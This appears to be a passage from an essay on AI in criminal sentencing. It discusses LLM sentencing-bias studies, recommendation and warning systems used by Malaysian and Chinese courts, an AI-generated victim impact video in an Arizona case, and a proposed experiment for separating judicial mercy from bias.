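Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on Trial*, did ask models for prison terms. They took 1,100 Chinese judgments and changed one fact at a time, such as the defendant's sex or ethnicity, the judge's age, or whether the court broadcast the trial. They left out types of crime in which the law might make the fact relevant. This gave them 177,100 versions of the cases, which they used to test 16 models in three ways:

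- inconsistency, which is how often the sentence changes when the fact does;
- bias, which is whether the changes tend to go in one direction;
- imbalanced inaccuracy, which is whether the model strays further from the real sentence for one group than for another.

Bias, accuracy and consistency are measured separately, so a model can do well on one and badly on another. Suppose a man and a woman each received 150 months for the same crime, and a model gives him 100 and her 200. The model is biased against women but equally inaccurate for both. A model that often changed its sentences at random would be inconsistent without being biased.

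All three problems were widespread. Bias was strongest for personal characteristics, and neither larger nor newer models were significantly fairer. More inconsistent models tended to be less biased, while models that predicted the real sentences more accurately tended to be more biased. The accurate models may have learned the judges' prejudices along with their better habits, as critics of learning from past sentences would expect, but a comparison of 16 models cannot establish this.

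Hu and colleagues count any consistent effect of a defendant's ethnicity or age on the sentence as bias, which is right for ethnicity but less clearly right for age. A model that gave a 19-year-old a shorter sentence than a 40-year-old for the same crime would do badly on their test, although many people think youth is a good reason for leniency.

Models also have to find the relevant facts before they can weigh them. *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (2026) describes a Chinese system in which one model extracts the sentencing factors from a case and, during its training, another model scores the extractions. Three legal experts also scored the factors from 200 cases, and the best of three scoring models agreed with them almost as closely as they agreed with each other. This supports using models to check the reading of a case file, but it does not show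 whether the resulting sentence is deserved.

### Recommendations in Malaysia and warnings in China

Some courts already use programs that recommend the sentence itself. In 2020, courts in the Malaysian states of Sabah and Sarawak began testing one for drug possession and rape. Sarawak Information Systems, a company owned by the Sarawak government, developed it from cases decided between 2014 and 2019. As in Chiao's proposal, the court enters the facts of a case, the program recommends a sentence based on past ones, and the judge may depart from it. The developers removed race from the data, though other facts could still act as proxies for it.

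The Khazanah Research Institute in Malaysia found that judges followed the program's recommendation in a third of the cases it examined. Some judges went lower because of mitigating facts and others went higher because they thought the recommended sentence would not deter, so they evidently still disagreed about the purpose of sentencing.

Hamid Ismail represented a client who was sentenced with the program's help for possessing a small amount of drugs. He told the Thomson Reuters Foundation in 2022 that he thought using the program was unconstitutional. He pointed out that Malaysia's code of criminal procedure did not provide for it, and he thought the recommended sentence was too harsh. If the judge follows the recommendation, the defence also faces Loomis's problem of arguing against a figure it cannot check.

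Chinese courts have used programs differently, to check a sentence that a judge has already drafted. Courts in Jiangsu province, for example, developed a system that extracts the facts of a case and measures how far the draft deviates from sentences in similar cases. If the gap is large, the system warns the judge and can alert the judge's superiors. The system is separate from the written guidelines that set the percentages Chinese judges apply.

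A warning of this kind would catch many of the extreme sentences in the 1974 experiment. It could also discourage mercy, because the program can't distinguish a judge who releases a mother most judges would imprison from a judge who has made a mistake. The judge can explain her decision, but if she wants to avoid trouble with her superiors, she may find it easier to impose the usual sentence.

Accounts differ on how much freedom judges in China have. In July 2022 the *South China Morning Post* reported that judges had to consult an AI system on every case and explain in writing if they rejected its recommendation. In December that year, China's highest court told courts that AI output was only for reference and could not replace a judge's decision, and that judges remained responsible for their rulings. Little is publicly known about how often an AI warning leads a judge to change a draft.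 A defendant would also struggle to challenge a warning, since it comes before the judgment and need not appear in it.

### How much advice changes decisions

Malaysian judges followed a third of the program's recommendations, but that rate does not measure how much the program influenced them. A judge who imposes the recommended 10 months might have chosen 10 months anyway, and one who imposes 12 might have chosen 18 without the recommendation. To measure the program's influence, researchers need to compare these sentences with those in similar cases where judges had no recommendation.

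*Man and machine*, by Arthur Dyevre and Ahmad Shahvaroughi, reviews studies comparing judges with machines. Most of the studies concern American risk scores, not recommended sentences. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that these decision aids have had "at most modest effects" on decisions before trial and at sentencing.

The best evidence comes from the first randomised trial in real courts, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges deciding whether to release defendants before trial saw a risk assessment in some cases and not in others. When they saw it, they agreed with its recommendation about 70 per cent of the time, but they were no better at predicting who would reoffend than without it.

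An earlier review of 22 less rigorous studies suggested a larger effect. On average, the odds of imprisonment with a risk tool were 0.63 times the odds without one. If half of offenders would go to prison without a tool, about 39 per cent would go with one. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, so the randomised trial deserves more weight.

*Man and machine* describes a study of 62 judges in which some who overruled the algorithm did better than it would have. They seemed to make good use of details it lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. Others made worse decisions because they gave too much weight to facts that predicted little, such as an address in another state.

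Judges in these studies often ignored the advice, so automation bias looks less threatening than Taylor feared when he described Judge Joe, who always follows the program. But judges may treat a recommended sentence differently from a risk score, because it covers the whole decision they have to make. The advice's modest effects also weaken Chiao's case for advisory predictions, which depends on judges taking them into account.

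### Is it good to ignore sympathy?

Posner and Saran consider whether GPT-4o judged better than the human judges because it ignored a legally irrelevant fact. They reject the idea, mainly because law students ignored it too, and few people think students make better judges than professionals. That reason is not enough, because experienced judges may be better than students at most of their work and still be worse at setting aside their feelings about a defendant, just as doctors with decades of experience have bad habits that students have not yet picked up.

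Posner and Saran argue more convincingly that departing from a rule can be a strength when the rule would give a bad result. But whether it is a strength depends on what the judge is deciding. In the war-crimes appeal, a judge who let Horvat off because he was sorry would have applied a different law to his victims than to Vuković's. At sentencing, a judge who ignored sincere remorse would miss something that Tasioulas counts as a ground for mercy and that many legal systems recognise.

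Even at sentencing, some appeals to a judge's feelings don't deserve a response, as the Arizona case *State v. Horcasitas* shows. In 2021 Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey in a road-rage confrontation, and a jury convicted him of manslaughter. At the sentencing hearing, Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, played a video of an AI-generated likeness of her brother speaking a script she had written. The script expressed forgiveness for Horcasitas and the thought that in another life the two men could have been friends.

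The judge, Todd Lang, said "I love that AI" and called the forgiveness genuine, according to the ABA Journal's *Likeness of man killed in road-rage incident gives impact statement at sentencing*. He imposed ten and a half years for manslaughter, reportedly a year more than prosecutors asked for. Law360's *AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements* gives the range as seven to 21 years, though some reports called Lang's sentence the maximum.

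On 30 September 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but threw out the sentence. Brown (2026) explains in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer's sentencing unfair* that the appeal judges objected to the artificial part of the video, which presented the imagined words of Pelkey's sister as his own, but not to the real footage of him. Telling Lang that AI had made it did not solve the problem. The appeal judges could not determine exactly how the video had affected the sentence, but they found that Lang had relied on it and that this made the sentencing fundamentally unfair.

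The ruling still allows judges to be moved. *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge* (Gault, 2026) reports that Wales was prepared to read the same words aloud when Lang resentences Horcasitas. She defended the emotion in the video, arguing that a family has very little time to convey a whole life to a stranger. The appeal judges compared the video with an earlier case in which a judge saw photographs of a murdered police officer's children at his grave. Those photographs came close to the limit, but they recorded a real event.

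A program that read only a transcript would not see Pelkey's face or hear his voice, so neither could affect its sentence. But if the transcript named Pelkey as the speaker, the program could still attribute his sister's words to him. Its clear advantage over Lang is that a court could run the case again without the video and see how much the sentence changed, which is impossible with a judge who has already watched it.

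The direction of the effect is also uncertain. The video was worded as a plea for understanding, yet the sentence exceeded the prosecutors' request. Seeing the dead man apparently alive and forgiving may have made his death seem worse. If so, sympathy for the victim lengthened the sentence. A designer who wanted a program to show sympathy would therefore have to specify for whom, and how it should affect the sentence.

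### An experiment to separate mercy from bias

None of these studies can show whether a judge's leniency is mercy or favouritism. In the war-crimes experiment, the sympathetic defendant, Horvat, was a Croat and the unsympathetic one was a Serb. A judge who favoured Horvat might have been moved by his remorse or prejudiced against Serbs, and the results would look the same.

A better experiment would vary the ground for mercy and the offender's group separately. Researchers could write four versions of the getaway driver's file, varying whether she is the only carer of a small child and whether she belongs to group A or group B. Each judge would choose a sentence for one version. Suppose the average sentences were these.

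| | No child | Sole carer of a child |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 24 months | 18 months |
| Group B | 24 months | 23 months |

Judges take six months off the sentence for a carer in group A but only one month off for a carer in group B. Researchers who varied only whether the driver had a child would find an average reduction of three and a half months and might call it mercy. If they varied only the group, using drivers without children, they would find no bias. The bias is in how much mercy judges show carers in each group, and researchers can see it only by comparing the average sentences for drivers with and without children in both groups.

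Hu and colleagues change one fact at a time, which could miss most of this. If one driver in ten were a carer, switching the group in every file would change the average sentence by only half a month.

The judges should also state the sentence they think the driver deserves before any reduction, as McLeod proposes for real courts. If they thought drivers in group B deserved more for the same robbery, they would be biased in judging desert. Some weeks later, they should sentence a disguised copy of the same file. The differences between each judge's two answers would show how much of the spread is error that even the judge could not defend.

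If sentences for one file had a standard deviation of 12 months, such an experiment would need about 180 judges for each version, or 720 in all, to detect the five-month difference between the two reductions four times out of five. It would need fewer if each judge sentenced many different offenders. The 50 judges in 1974 returned 1,442 responses, so the work is feasible if courts co-operate.

Models are much easier to obtain for a study than judges. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) gave identical prompts to 20 model set-ups acting as judges, and researchers could do the same with the driver's four files. They would need to test many models, because running one model a thousand times shows only how that model sentences.

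They could also train a program on the human judges' sentences without telling it which group each driver belonged to. If no other fact revealed the group, and the groups were equal in size, its best prediction under squared error would be 24 months for drivers without a child and 20.5 for carers in both groups. The program would keep the judges' average mercy towards carers but remove their favouritism. Carers in group B would serve two and a half months less than under the judges, and carers in group A would serve that much more.
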